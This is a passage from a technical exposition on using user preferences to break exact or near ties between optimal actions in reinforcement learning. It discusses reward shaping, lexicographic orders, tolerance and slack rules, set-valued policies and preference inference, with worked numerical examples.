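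On the tile left of the centre, the tie disappears. Moving right leads to the centre, from which the expected trip takes 2.564 steps, while moving up leads to the top left corner, from which it takes 2.568. The centre is slightly better because a slip there can still bring the robot closer to the goal in either direction. Allowing for the chance that the move itself fails, going right shortens the expected trip by 0.003 steps. No user would notice the difference, but under the strict definition, going up is now an error.

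### Bonuses that keep a tie and bonuses that break it

An obvious way to add a preference to a task is to give the agent extra reward for doing what the user likes. Researchers already use such bonuses to speed up learning, but this practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

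Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which changes to the reward are safe. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. The other is to give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The new optimal values are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted term does not depend on the action, so every action in a state shifts by the same amount, and both ties and gaps stay as they were.

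Suppose a user likes the top middle tile, and the designer tries to encode this preference with potentials of 3 for that tile, 2 for the centre, and 0 for the right middle tile and the goal. Moving up from the centre now earns a bonus of $0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 0.7$, while moving right earns −2. But the next move, from the top middle tile to the goal, loses 3. The total is $-1 + 0.7 + 0.9 \times (10 - 3) = 6$ for going up and $-1 - 2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 6$ for going right. The discounted loss on the second move cancels the advantage of moving up on the first, so the routes still tie.

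Potential-based shaping therefore cannot express a preference between tied options. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added reward can make the agent suboptimal in some environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, later work weakened a condition that their proof placed on the transition rule. So a designer who wants to break ties must use a kind of bonus that is not safe in every environment.

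Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, study one such bonus. They subtract a cost from the task reward that grows as the outcome of an action differs more from a preferred distribution of outcomes, and they multiply this cost by a weight $\beta$. In their simplest example, two actions both earn a task reward of 1. The first always leads to outcome 1 and the second to outcome 2, while the preferred distribution is 75% outcome 1 and 25% outcome 2. Their costs are $\log(4/3) \approx 0.29$ and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so their values are

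$$1 - 0.29\,\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 1.39\,\beta.$$

Any positive weight makes the first action better. Wu and colleagues use this example to warn that shaping can break ties. Under the tie-breaker definition, breaking the tie is the desired result, because the agent follows the preference and still earns the full task reward of 1.

In a second example of theirs, the task reward and the preference conflict. One action earns a task reward of 1 with a preference penalty of $\log 4$, and the other earns 0 with no penalty. The agent does the task when $\beta$ is below $1/\log 4 \approx 0.72$, and above that it gives up the task reward to satisfy the preference.

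Wu and colleagues also trained agents to fetch a key and unlock a door in a grid world. With the bonus weighted at 0.01, the agents succeeded 98% of the time, against 90.5% without it, averaged over three runs each. This is little evidence about preference in the narrow sense, because the "preference" was for being close to the goal.

### How small a weight is small enough

The conflict example suggests that a bonus is harmless if its weight is small enough, and we can prove this for a fixed finite problem. Let $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the task reward $R$ and a preference reward $P$, and let the agent maximise $R + eP$ for some positive weight $e$. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so unless all of them are optimal for the task, the highest task return exceeds the next highest by some gap $D > 0$. Let $B$ be the difference between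 the highest and lowest return under $P$.

Take $\pi^*$ to be a policy that is optimal for the task and, among those, has the highest return under $P$. Compare it with any deterministic policy $\pi$ that is suboptimal for the task:

$$\big[J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi)\big] - e\,\big[J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi^*)\big] \;\ge\; D - eB.$$

The left side is the advantage of $\pi^*$ in combined return, and it is positive whenever $e < D/B$. If $\pi$ is also optimal for the task, the first bracket is zero, and $\pi^*$ does at least as well because its return under $P$ is no lower. The agent therefore puts the task first and uses the preference only to choose among tied policies.

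With $D = 1$ and $B = 8$, the weight $e$ must be below $D/B = 0.125$. Suppose the best policy for the task has a task return of 10 and a preference return of 0, and the next best has 9 and 8. With $e = 0.1$, the totals are 10 and 9.8, so the agent chooses the best policy for the task. With $e = 0.2$, they are 10 and 10.6, so it chooses the other policy. The limit cannot be any higher in general, because in the conflict example, where $D = 1$ and $B = \log 4$, the agent switches at exactly $D/B$.

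Random policies need one more step because, as Wu and colleagues point out, they may have no smallest gap. A robot that takes a wrong turn one time in a million loses, on average, only a millionth of the return it would lose by always taking that turn. But the returns of a random policy are weighted averages of the returns of deterministic policies. If any of those deterministic policies is suboptimal for the task, replacing it with $\pi^*$ raises the combined return, so the random policy did not maximize that return.

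Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for problems in which every state has a single best action. They also work out the opposite extreme, in which the weight on the preference grows without limit. The roles then reverse, and the agent satisfies the preference as well as it can and uses the task reward only to break the remaining ties.

No single weight works for every problem, because $D$ depends on the problem. For any weight $e$, suppose one option has a task return of $e/2$ and a preference return of 0, and another has a task return of 0 and a preference return of 1. Their totals are $e/2$ and $e$, so the agent picks the option that is worse for the task. Even an ordinary problem can require a very small weight. On the slippery nine tiles, starting to the left of the centre, the gap is at most a few thousandths of a step, so a preference with a range of 8 would need a weight below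 about 0.0005. An agent that learns by trial and error would then have trouble telling the preference from noise in its estimates.

### An ordering that no reward expresses

One can avoid the weight by comparing options on the task first, and on preference only if they tie on the task. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way words are ordered in a dictionary, by first letter and then by second letter if the first letters match.

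Assigning a single number to each pair of task value and preference value cannot reproduce this order over all possible pairs. For each task value $x$, the pairs $(x,0)$ and $(x,1)$ would need two different numbers, and the intervals between those numbers could not overlap for different values of $x$. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers $x$ than rational numbers.

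Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, use a "tie-breaking criterion" of this form as an example of a goal that no expected reward can express. The commuter's coffee shops show why. The loud shop A and the quiet shop B both have a task value of 5, so she ranks B above A. Suppose a colleague sometimes brings coffee to her door. A delivery has a task value of 10, so she ranks it above both shops.

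The last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms requires that some lottery between A and the delivered coffee be exactly as good to her as B. But if the lottery gives her even a one-in-a-million chance of delivery, its task value is 5.000005, so she prefers it to B. If the chance is zero, the lottery is the same as A, and she prefers B. No lottery matches B exactly, so the axiom fails and no expected reward can represent the ordering.

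Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that optimal policies still exist if the ordering satisfies the other three axioms, as this one does. The agent can then work backwards through the steps, choosing a best action at each one, much as it does with a single reward. The proof covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, including tasks where the next observation depends on the whole history. The two criteria can apply to whole trips, so a user's preference could depend on the overall shape of a route.

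This is consistent with the small-weight result, because in one finite problem a small enough weight makes the agent choose the same policy as the lexicographic order. The order also ranks lotteries that never arise in that problem, and any fixed weight ranks some of those wrongly. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, conclude more broadly that a single reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

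The strict definition also looks harsh in this example, because a commuter who followed it would put up with loud music every morning for a one-in-a-million chance of free delivery.

### Learning two rewards in order

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) turns this ordering into learning algorithms. The simplest builds on Q-learning, a standard method. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of $Q^*$ for every state and action and corrects it after each move. The lexicographic version keeps a separate table of estimates for each reward, here $Q_1$ for the task and $Q_2$ for the preference.

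To choose an action in state $s$, the agent first keeps only the actions whose task value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best:

$$A_1(s) = \{a : Q_1(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - \tau\}.$$

It then filters what is left by the preference:

$$A_2(s) = \{a \in A_1(s) : Q_2(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_1(s)} Q_2(s,a') - \tau\}.$$

Finally, it picks at random from $A_2(s)$. To keep exploring, it sometimes takes a completely random action instead, but less and less often.

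After moving to a new state $s'$, the agent updates $Q_1$ as in ordinary Q-learning. It updates $Q_2$ by

$$Q_2(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_2(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[P(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_1(s')} Q_2(s',a')\Big],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new observation moves the old estimate. The maximum covers only actions that are acceptable for the task in the next state. (The main text of the paper has the filtered set for $s$ here. The supplement corrects it to $s'$.)

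This restriction is needed, for example, when an agent reaches a fork whose left and right branches take equally long. The right branch is a quiet street that the user values at 1. The left branch passes a rose garden. She values walking through it at 3, but that detour adds a minute. Without the restriction, the agent would value the left branch at 3 and take it. The task would then rule out the detour, so the user would get neither the garden nor the quiet street. With the restriction, the agent values the left branch at 0 and goes right.

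Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Either the discount factors are below 1 or every policy eventually reaches an end state. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed while the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The fifth condition limits the tolerance:

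$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \ne a'} |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')|,$$

where $q_i$ is the true value that $Q_i$ estimates.

As printed, the fifth condition cannot hold if any two actions tie exactly, because the right side is then 0. That would exclude the only problems in which the second reward can affect the choice of action. The supplement repeats the condition but explicitly discusses tied actions, and its proof uses the condition only to ensure that the filtered sets eventually match the exact sets of best actions. The intended limit must therefore be the smallest nonzero gap. The argument then works, because once the estimates are accurate enough, tied actions differ by less than $\tau$ and are both kept, while every worse action falls short by more than $\tau$ and is removed.

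On the original nine tiles, the smallest non-zero gap in task value is about 3.08, so almost any sensible tolerance works. With the slightly sticky tile, the smallest gap is 0.09, so a tolerance of 0.1 would wrongly count some worse moves as ties.

A tolerance of zero, as in an earlier algorithm from 1998, has the opposite problem. While the agent is still learning, it may estimate the values of two tied actions as 8.003 and 7.998. It would discard the second, so the preference could not affect the choice between them. Skalse and colleagues warn that the same can happen if the tolerance shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates.

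Skalse and colleagues also tested versions with neural networks, with safety as the first reward and performance as the second. In a large grid with dangerous squares, the Q-learning version was the safest of all the methods but earned no reward for reaching the goal. Two other versions with the same priorities earned the most, so the ordering itself did not cause the failure. In a simulated road junction, every method had about as many collisions as a random driver, but the agents with ranked rewards still got better at reaching their destination. They call this failing gracefully. The same behavior would be less desirable in a robot that failed at its task but still satisfied its user's preferences.

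Later methods vary the same scheme. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adjusts a policy directly and allows only changes that do not work against a higher priority, but it guarantees only a local optimum. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) filters actions in the same way but sets the tolerance to zero for the last criterion, because no later criterion remains to choose among the actions it keeps.

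In all of these algorithms, the designer chooses the tolerance, and Skalse and colleagues concede that she cannot generally know the smallest gap in advance. On the slippery floor, she would have to set the tolerance below 0.003 of a step to be sure of excluding every worse move. She may well prefer a larger tolerance, and Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on how much task reward she can lose by using one.

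## Near ties: how much reward a preference may cost

Tripathi and colleagues let a person treat rewards of \$1,000,000 and \$1,000,001 as tied because they are "close enough", but their poster gives no rule for how close two rewards must be to count as tied.

Suppose the limit is \$1 and each smaller sum comes in a slightly nicer envelope. She takes \$1,000,000 over \$1,000,001, then \$999,999 over \$1,000,000, and so on. After about a million swaps she has nothing left, although each swap cost her only \$1.

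### Equal enough is not transitive

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied this pattern in 1956 and called it a semiorder. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she still prefers the first cup to the last.

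To write this down, give each option $x$ a value $u(x)$ and fix a threshold $\tau$. She prefers $x$ to $y$ only if

$$u(x) > u(y) + \tau,$$

and she is indifferent if the two values differ by $\tau$ or less. Her preferences are still transitive, since if $x$ beats $y$ by more than $\tau$ and $y$ beats $z$ by more than $\tau$, then $x$ beats $z$ by more than $2\tau$. Her indifference is not.

The human reward, $R_H$, must give a suboptimal choice the same value as the best option. If an observer sees a person take \$1,000,000 over \$1,000,001 on one day and \$999,999 over \$1,000,000 on another, all three sums must have the same value. Equality is transitive, so after enough such choices, each a dollar lower, her $R_H$ would give \$1 and \$1,000,001 the same value. To describe her correctly, the observer has to give the sums different values and add a threshold for differences too small to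 affect her choice, which the poster does not do.

A threshold can also make choices circular when a preference breaks the near ties. Take the commuter again, with coffee worth 10 and each minute of travel subtracting 1. Shop A is 5 minutes away and loud, shop B is 6 minutes away and quieter, and shop C is 7 minutes away and silent. She ignores differences of up to a minute, so she picks B over A and C over B because they are quieter. But A is two minutes closer than C, so she picks A over C. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described such rules as lexicographic semiorders. The exact lexicographic order violates only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but adding a tolerance makes it violate transitivity as well.

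Measuring the tolerance from the best available option avoids the circle within any one decision. If all three shops are open, the best is worth 5, so A and B count as tied and she goes to B. Skalse and colleagues' learning algorithm filters options this way. In their supplement, they also mention rounding the values and using the rounding error as the tolerance. Rounding restores transitivity because options in the same bin have the same number, but the bins have arbitrary edges. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, separates 4.49 from 4.51 but ties 4.51 with 5.49.

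### The same small loss at every step

Even with the best option as the reference point, losses can add up over time, because the agent works out a new best at every step and forgets what it has already given up. Suppose an agent may take any action whose $Q^*$ is within $\tau$ of the best. It can lose up to $\tau$ now, up to $\tau$ again at the next step, and so on. With discounting, the total is at most

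$$\tau + \gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

Skalse and colleagues prove that this limits how much task reward their algorithm loses once it has finished learning, whatever tolerance the designer picks. A tolerance of 0.1 can reduce task reward by up to 1 when the discount factor is 0.9, and by up to 10 when it is 0.99.

They also show that the bound cannot be improved, using a problem with one state and two actions. One action earns 0.1 at every step and the other earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best possible return is 10. Taking the unrewarded action once and acting optimally afterwards gives 9.9, which is within the tolerance, so the two actions count as tied. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of the unrewarded action gets a return of 0.

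A designer can also work backward from an acceptable total loss to a tolerance per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the total loss below 1 requires a tolerance of 0.01 per step, which is safe but often too small to be useful. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an earlier method with such a guarantee and report that the tolerances it needs are generally too tight to leave room for what users want. According to another group they cite, ignoring this limit on the tolerance can still work well in practice, though the guarantee no longer holds.

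Small percentage losses also compound. Suppose the only reward is 1 for survival at the end of treatment, and at each decision a doctor may choose a treatment that lowers the patient's chance of survival by 2% of its current value. Ten such choices reduce the chance to $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$ of what it could have been, and 35 reduce it to less than half.

### Thresholds and slacks

A designer can express a tolerance in several ways. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. The first is an absolute threshold, so any trip of 30 minutes or less is good enough. The second is a relative slack, where the extra time allowed is a proportion of the fastest trip's time. With an absolute slack, the extra time is a fixed amount, such as 5 minutes. The table gives the longest acceptable trip, in minutes, on three days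 with different traffic.

| Fastest trip | Threshold of 30 minutes | Slack of 5 minutes | Slack of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| 28 | 30 | 33 | 33.6 |
| 35 | 35 | 40 | 42 |

On the worst day no route meets the threshold, so the user has to take the fastest one. That makes sense if she has a train to catch. The slacks give her some choice every day, but they would let her miss the train.

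For whole trips, a threshold also avoids Luce's problem. Tercan and Prabhu cut every value off at the threshold before comparing, so all trips under 30 minutes get the same number. Ties between trips are then transitive, because two trips tie only when their numbers are equal.

Thresholds cause problems when an agent applies them at every step. A traveller who keeps checking whether she can arrive within 30 minutes from now may always find that she can, yet never arrive. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 6. Three moves from the goal, stepping away is worth $0.9 \times 7.29 \approx 6.56$, which meets the threshold, so the robot may do it. It may then step back and repeat the cycle forever. With a threshold of 10, only the last move into the goal meets the threshold, and the robot has to ignore the preference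 everywhere else.

Tercan and Prabhu found the same dilemma in a maze where the agent should reach the goal first and avoid unpleasant tiles second. They argue that no uniform threshold or slack guarantees success in this kind of task. Their alternative adjusts a policy using its total return on each objective. It found a policy that succeeded 90% of the time in 4 of 10 training runs on such a maze, so it can solve the problem, but not reliably.

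How much a slack allows depends on how the designer wrote the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged but halves what an absolute slack allows. Doubling doesn't change what a relative slack allows, but adding a constant to every option's value does. With coffee worth 10 and a 5-minute trip, the commuter's best value is 5, and a 20% slack allows one extra minute. Every shop sells the same coffee, so raising its worth to 100 adds 90 to every option. Her best value is then 95, and the same slack allows 19 extra minutes.

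Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, prefer a relative slack for medical decisions because a loss that is acceptable for a fairly healthy patient may be devastating for a very sick one. An absolute slack of 5 percentage points would let a healthy patient's chance of survival fall from 95% to 90%, but it would also let a sick patient's chance fall from 10% to 5%, half of what it was. With a relative slack of 5%, the sick patient's chance could fall only to 9.5%.

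But the same slack lowers the healthier patient's chance of survival from 95% to 90.25%, which nearly doubles her risk of dying, from 5% to 9.75%. That is almost five extra deaths per hundred patients like her, compared with half a death per hundred of the sick ones. A doctor who thinks in terms of deaths rather than survivals would find the relative slack far too generous for the patients with the most to lose. Whether a given percentage is a small loss therefore depends on what it is a percentage of, which someone has to decide first.

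### Offering a set of actions

The agent can also leave the choice among near ties to a person. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2011) considers systems that advise someone, such as a doctor or a pilot, who then decides. An ordinary policy gives one action in each state, which leaves the person little to decide. The paper proposes a policy $\Pi$ that gives a set of acceptable actions, $\Pi(s)$, for each state $s$. The user picks from this set based on factors that the reward leaves out, such as side effects or cost. Tang and colleagues call this a set-valued policy because the rule itself involves no chance.

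The designer does not know what the user will pick, so Milani Fard and Pineau judge the policy by its worst case:

$$V^\Pi(s) = \min_{a \in \Pi(s)} Q^\Pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\Pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\Pi(s')\big].$$

These are the usual equations with a minimum in place of the maximum, as if an opponent were choosing from the offered actions. So one can compute this value by reversing the sign of every reward and solving an ordinary decision problem in which only those actions are available.

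The worst case can occur even though users are not opponents, because a user with a steady preference makes the same choice repeatedly. If that choice always earns slightly less reward, her losses add up instead of averaging out, and she gets the worst case just by being consistent.

A set-valued policy is acceptable with margin $\zeta$ if its worst case is close to the optimum from every state:

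$$V^\Pi(s) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest $Q^*$ in state $s$. The obvious way to build such a policy is to offer every action with $Q^*(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)$. Tang and colleagues point out that this does not work. $Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour after the present action, but the user will face another set at the next step and may again pick something worse than the best.

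### Ten steps with a liked action

A small example shows how large the error can be. A task has ten steps and no discounting. At each step the user can take the good action, which earns 1, or the action she likes, which earns 0. Either way she moves on to the next step, and the last step adds 100. The best possible return is 110, so with a 2% margin the worst-case return from the start must be at least 107.8.

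With $k$ steps left, the optimum is $100 + k$ and the limit is 98% of that, or $98 + 0.98k$. Taking the liked action once and the good action afterwards gives $99 + k$, which is always above the limit, so the liked action passes the $Q^*$ test at all ten steps. A user who takes it every time ends with 100. This is 9% below the optimum of 110, a loss more than four times the 2% margin.

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to judge each action by what can happen under the very policy they are building:

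$$\Pi(s) = \{a : Q^\Pi(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}.$$

They call this near-greedy. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, but in the ten-step task one can solve it by working backwards:

- With one step left, the optimum is 101 and the limit is 98.98. The liked action gives 100 and passes.
- With two steps left, the limit is 99.96. The liked action earns 0, and the worst that can follow is 100. It passes by 0.04.
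- With three steps left, the limit is 100.94. The liked action again leads to a worst case of 100, so it fails, while the good action gives 101 and passes.

From there back to the start, each good action adds 1 to the worst case, while the limit rises by only 0.98 per step. The liked action gets closer to the limit but would meet it again only if 50 steps were left. The near-greedy rule therefore offers the liked action only in the last two steps, and the worst case is 108.

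Milani Fard and Pineau's conservative rule is simpler, because it does not refer to the policy under construction. It assumes that the future will be as bad as the margin permits, and offers an action if

$$r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s).$$

In the ten-step task, both actions lead to the same next step, so their future rewards are equal and the test compares only immediate rewards. The liked action passes if its reward is at least 98% of the good action's. It fails in the first nine steps, where its reward is 0 and the threshold is 0.98, but passes in the last step, where its reward is 100 and the good action's is 101.

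| Rule | Steps that offer the liked action | Worst case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ test | all ten | 100 | 9.1% |
| Near-greedy | last two | 108 | 1.8% |
| Conservative | last one | 109 | 0.9% |

The conservative rule can exclude all near ties. If an action earns no immediate reward, $1-\zeta$ cancels from both sides and leaves $Q^*(s,a) \ge V^*(s)$, which only an optimal action satisfies. In a task that gives reward only at the end, such as keeping a patient alive, the rule allows only exact ties until the final step, whatever the margin, so it amounts to the strict tie-breaker definition. Tang and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated frozen lake where nearly all the reward comes from reaching the goal, and the conservative rule produced no near ties.

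### Which steps get the freedom

The near-greedy rule gives the user her choice of action in the last two steps. The worst case from the start may be up to 2.2 below the optimum, and each liked action reduces the reward by 1, so the margin would allow any of the 45 pairs of steps out of ten. The rule picks the last two because it works backwards and uses up the margin as early as it can in that order. A user who cares most about the first two steps doesn't get the action she likes in either of them.

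She can't have both pairs, because offering the liked action at four steps lowers the worst case to 106. Milani Fard and Pineau warn of this problem with their own example, in which two acceptable policies combine into an unacceptable one. Which actions an agent can safely offer in one state depends on what it offers in the others.

The paper's own method searches for the policy that offers the most actions in total. The search is slow and, according to the paper, practical only up to a few hundred state-action pairs. It would not help the user in the ten-step task either, since all 45 pairs of steps offer equally many actions. The task also contradicts the paper's remark that every acceptable policy to which nothing more can be added must include the conservative one, which here means offering the liked action in the last step. A policy that offers it in the first two steps is acceptable,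 but adding the last step would lower the worst case to 107, which is too low to be acceptable.

A limit on the total loss would let the user decide where to use the action she likes. If the agent offered that action only until she had used it twice, she could use it wherever she chose and still finish with at least 108. In their poster, Tripathi and colleagues want a similar limit, a lower bound on cumulative reward over the whole task.

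*Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) limits the loss in the whole return. Any policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best is acceptable, and the agent looks for the one among them that is most robust to noisy sensors. The same scheme can be applied to a user's preference instead of robustness. With $\epsilon = 2.2$ in the ten-step task, a user could have the liked action at two steps of her choice and, with probability 0.2, at a third.

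This flexibility can let losses fall unevenly. The expected return in their scheme is an average over the possible starting states, so an average loss of 1 might be a loss of 1 from every start or a loss of 100 from one start in a hundred. A limit on the total can also let the whole loss occur at one bad moment. To prevent that, Tang and colleagues require the margin to hold in every state, because a patient who has become very sick needs good treatment from then on, however well the earlier decisions went.

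### When the near-greedy rule has no answer

Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one near-greedy policy exists if the agent can never return to a state it has left and no reward is negative. The ten-step task satisfies both conditions. The proof works backwards from the end, as above, and shows that the optimal action always stays in the set.

Without the first condition, the rule can contradict itself. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a robot is one move from a goal worth 1 and can also step back to the previous tile. The discount factor is 0.9, and the margin is 20%, which sets the limit at 0.8. If the policy does not offer stepping back, then stepping back once and returning is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which is above the limit, so the policy should offer it. But if the policy offers it, the user might step back every time and never reach the goal. The worst case is then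 worth 0, so the policy should not offer it.

Negative rewards cause a different failure. Suppose the only action in a state has a reward of $-9$ and leads to a second state, where the user can choose a reward of 10 or 9. With a margin of 10%, both choices are acceptable in the second state. In the first state, the optimum is $-9 + 10 = 1$ and the limit is 0.9, but the worst case is $-9 + 9 = 0$. The only available action is therefore rejected, which leaves the policy with no action in that state. The small robot floor breaks both conditions, since the robot can walk in circles and every move has a reward of $-1$.

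These conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In simulated tasks with loops, Tang and colleagues found that the near-greedy method usually converged when the margin was small and the discount factor was not close to 1. They also suggest including the time or the number of earlier visits in the state, so that no state recurs. The robot in the corridor would then be in a different state each time it returned to the same position, and the policy could allow it to step back the first time but not the next.

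### Who sets the tolerance

All of these rules take the tolerance as given. In her thesis, Tripathi tries to derive it from the task. She runs the optimal policy many times and takes the range that contains 95% of its returns, which vary by chance. A user's behaviour is acceptable if its returns fall inside that range. She argues that anyone who uses the optimal policy already accepts that its returns will sometimes be low, so a preference whose returns are no lower than that adds no new kind of risk.

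This limit doesn't require anyone to pick a number, but it treats a steady loss the same as occasional bad luck. Suppose the best route to work takes 10 minutes on average and at most 15 on 95% of days. A route that always takes 14 minutes is within the limit every day, yet it adds about 15 hours of travel over 230 working days. In a task without chance, the limit allows too little instead of too much. On the original nine tiles, every optimal trip from a given start has the same return, so the range is a single value and only exact ties are acceptable. How much the weather or traffic varies has little to do with how much a person's wishes should count. Tripathi calls the limit very strict and hopes to relax it.

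Someone therefore has to choose the margin, and it seems reasonable to start with whoever bears the loss. A detour takes up the commuter's own time, so she can decide how many minutes are too few to matter. If a delivery robot takes the scenic route for one customer, the next customer waits, so the operator has a better claim than that first customer to set the margin. In medicine, the doctor may choose the margin while the patient bears the consequences, so the patient should at least know what it is.

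Few people could say what $\zeta$ they want, though. Tercan and Prabhu note that users can also state their preferences after seeing a range of solutions, or gradually during the search. In the ten-step task, a designer could show the user that two liked actions leave her with a total reward of 108 and ten leave her with 100, and ask which she prefers. This question is easier to answer than one about percentages, and it shows her the total loss, which a per-step tolerance does not show.

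### A tie-breaker or a trade-off

A tolerance can reflect uncertainty about which option is better, in which case a user who chooses between the options is breaking a tie as far as anyone can tell. Milani Fard and Pineau mention systems that learn from limited data, where the estimated best action may not be statistically distinguishable from the next best. The small tolerance in the algorithm by Skalse and colleagues also allows for errors in the estimates.

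A designer may also call two options tied because the known difference between them is too small to matter. For example, Milani Fard and Pineau write that the gap between two treatments may not be medically significant. This is reasonable for one decision, but not for a thousand in a row unless the designer also limits the total loss, because small losses can add up, as in Luce's example of the cups.

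In the ten-step task with a 2% margin, neither excuse applies. Everyone knows that the liked action lowers the reward by 1, and the designer has decided to let the user give up as much as 2.2. This is a trade-off, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues use that term for their own version. They write that robustness matters "but not at any price", and describe $\epsilon$ as controlling how much performance the agent may give up for robustness.

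This trade-off is unusual because it ignores the strength of the preference. If the agent maximised a weighted sum, with each liked action worth $w$ to the user, it would take the liked action at all ten steps when $w$ is above 1 and at none when $w$ is below 1. With a limit of 2.2 on the total loss, it takes the liked action twice, however much the user likes it. A weak preference can therefore reduce task reward by 2 units, while a strong preference that would require a loss of 3 is still held to the limit. However, the designer does not have to measure how strongly anyone feels, and the user cannot get more by exaggerating.

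Tripathi and colleagues avoid the word "trade-off" by treating two options as tied when the person sees no difference between them, so that in her view she gives nothing up. But somebody sets the tolerance on her behalf, and it may not match the differences she overlooks. If the tolerance is one minute, a robot fetching the commuter's coffee can go to the quiet shop a minute further away without finding out whether she overlooked the extra minute or gladly accepted it. The robot would need to find out only if it had to predict what she wants when the shop is two minutes further away.

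## Inferring a preference from behaviour

A robot must infer the commuter's preference from the behaviour it has observed to predict what she will do when the quiet shop is two minutes further away. It has one advantage over ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, because it already knows the task reward $R$. Any behaviour that $R$ doesn't explain must have another cause, though not necessarily her tastes.

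### Seventy equal routes

An exact tie, like the one between the 70 shortest routes on the five-by-five floor, is the easiest case. To notice that a person prefers one of them, an observer first has to know how someone without a preference would behave. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a person takes path $\zeta$ with probability

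$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward along the path and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with more reward are exponentially more likely, and paths with equal reward are equally likely. Many distributions over paths fit what an observer has measured about a person's trips, and this one adds the fewest assumptions about which path she favours.

Each shortest route should therefore account for 1 in 70 of the trips that follow a shortest route. If a person takes the same route on nine trips out of ten, her choice depends on something that $R$ does not contain, since random choice would produce this pattern only about once in 58 trillion sets of ten trips.

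The fitted model can pick this up only if the observer measures features that distinguish her favourite route from the others. If the only features are the number of moves and whether the robot reached the goal, her route looks the same as the other 69, and the model still gives each of them a probability of 1 in 70. With richer features, the model can add a bonus to her route. If the other routes stay tied, the bonus must be about 6.4 for the model to predict that she chooses this route on nine trips in ten, because $e^{6.4}$ is roughly $9 \times 69$. Each move subtracts 1 from the total, so a robot that maximised the total would accept six extra moves to take this route, although she has never given up even one move for it. A preference reward that counts only among tied routes would avoid this exaggeration.

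The baseline is also open to question. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one in which a person chooses action by action, according to $Q^*$. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Their model gives each path a probability of one third, while the action-based model gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each. On the five-by-five floor, a person who tosses a coin wherever two moves tie goes straight up the left edge one time in 16. An observer who expects 1 in 70 would conclude that she likes the left edge.

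In a test on 7,403 taxi trips around Pittsburgh, the path model's top prediction matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 50% for the action-based model. The test did not examine tied routes separately, so it is weak evidence about how people choose among tied options.

### Habits

Both baselines assume that a person without a preference picks at random, but people often don't. *Choice-induced inter-trial inhibition is modulated by idiosyncratic choice-consistency* reports an experiment in which 32 participants repeatedly chose between two targets that gave the same reward. Of these, 28 had the same favourite in both blocks of trials, compared with about 16 expected from random picking. Participants chose their favourite 71% of the time on average. That figure is somewhat inflated because a participant's favourite is defined as the target she chose more often,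 but this definition doesn't inflate the agreement between blocks.

When one target paid more, participants chose it 91% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 91% into a reward difference of 2.3, and the 71% for equal targets into a difference of 0.9. An observer who trusted the formula would conclude that the equal targets differed in reward by almost two fifths as much as the unequal ones.

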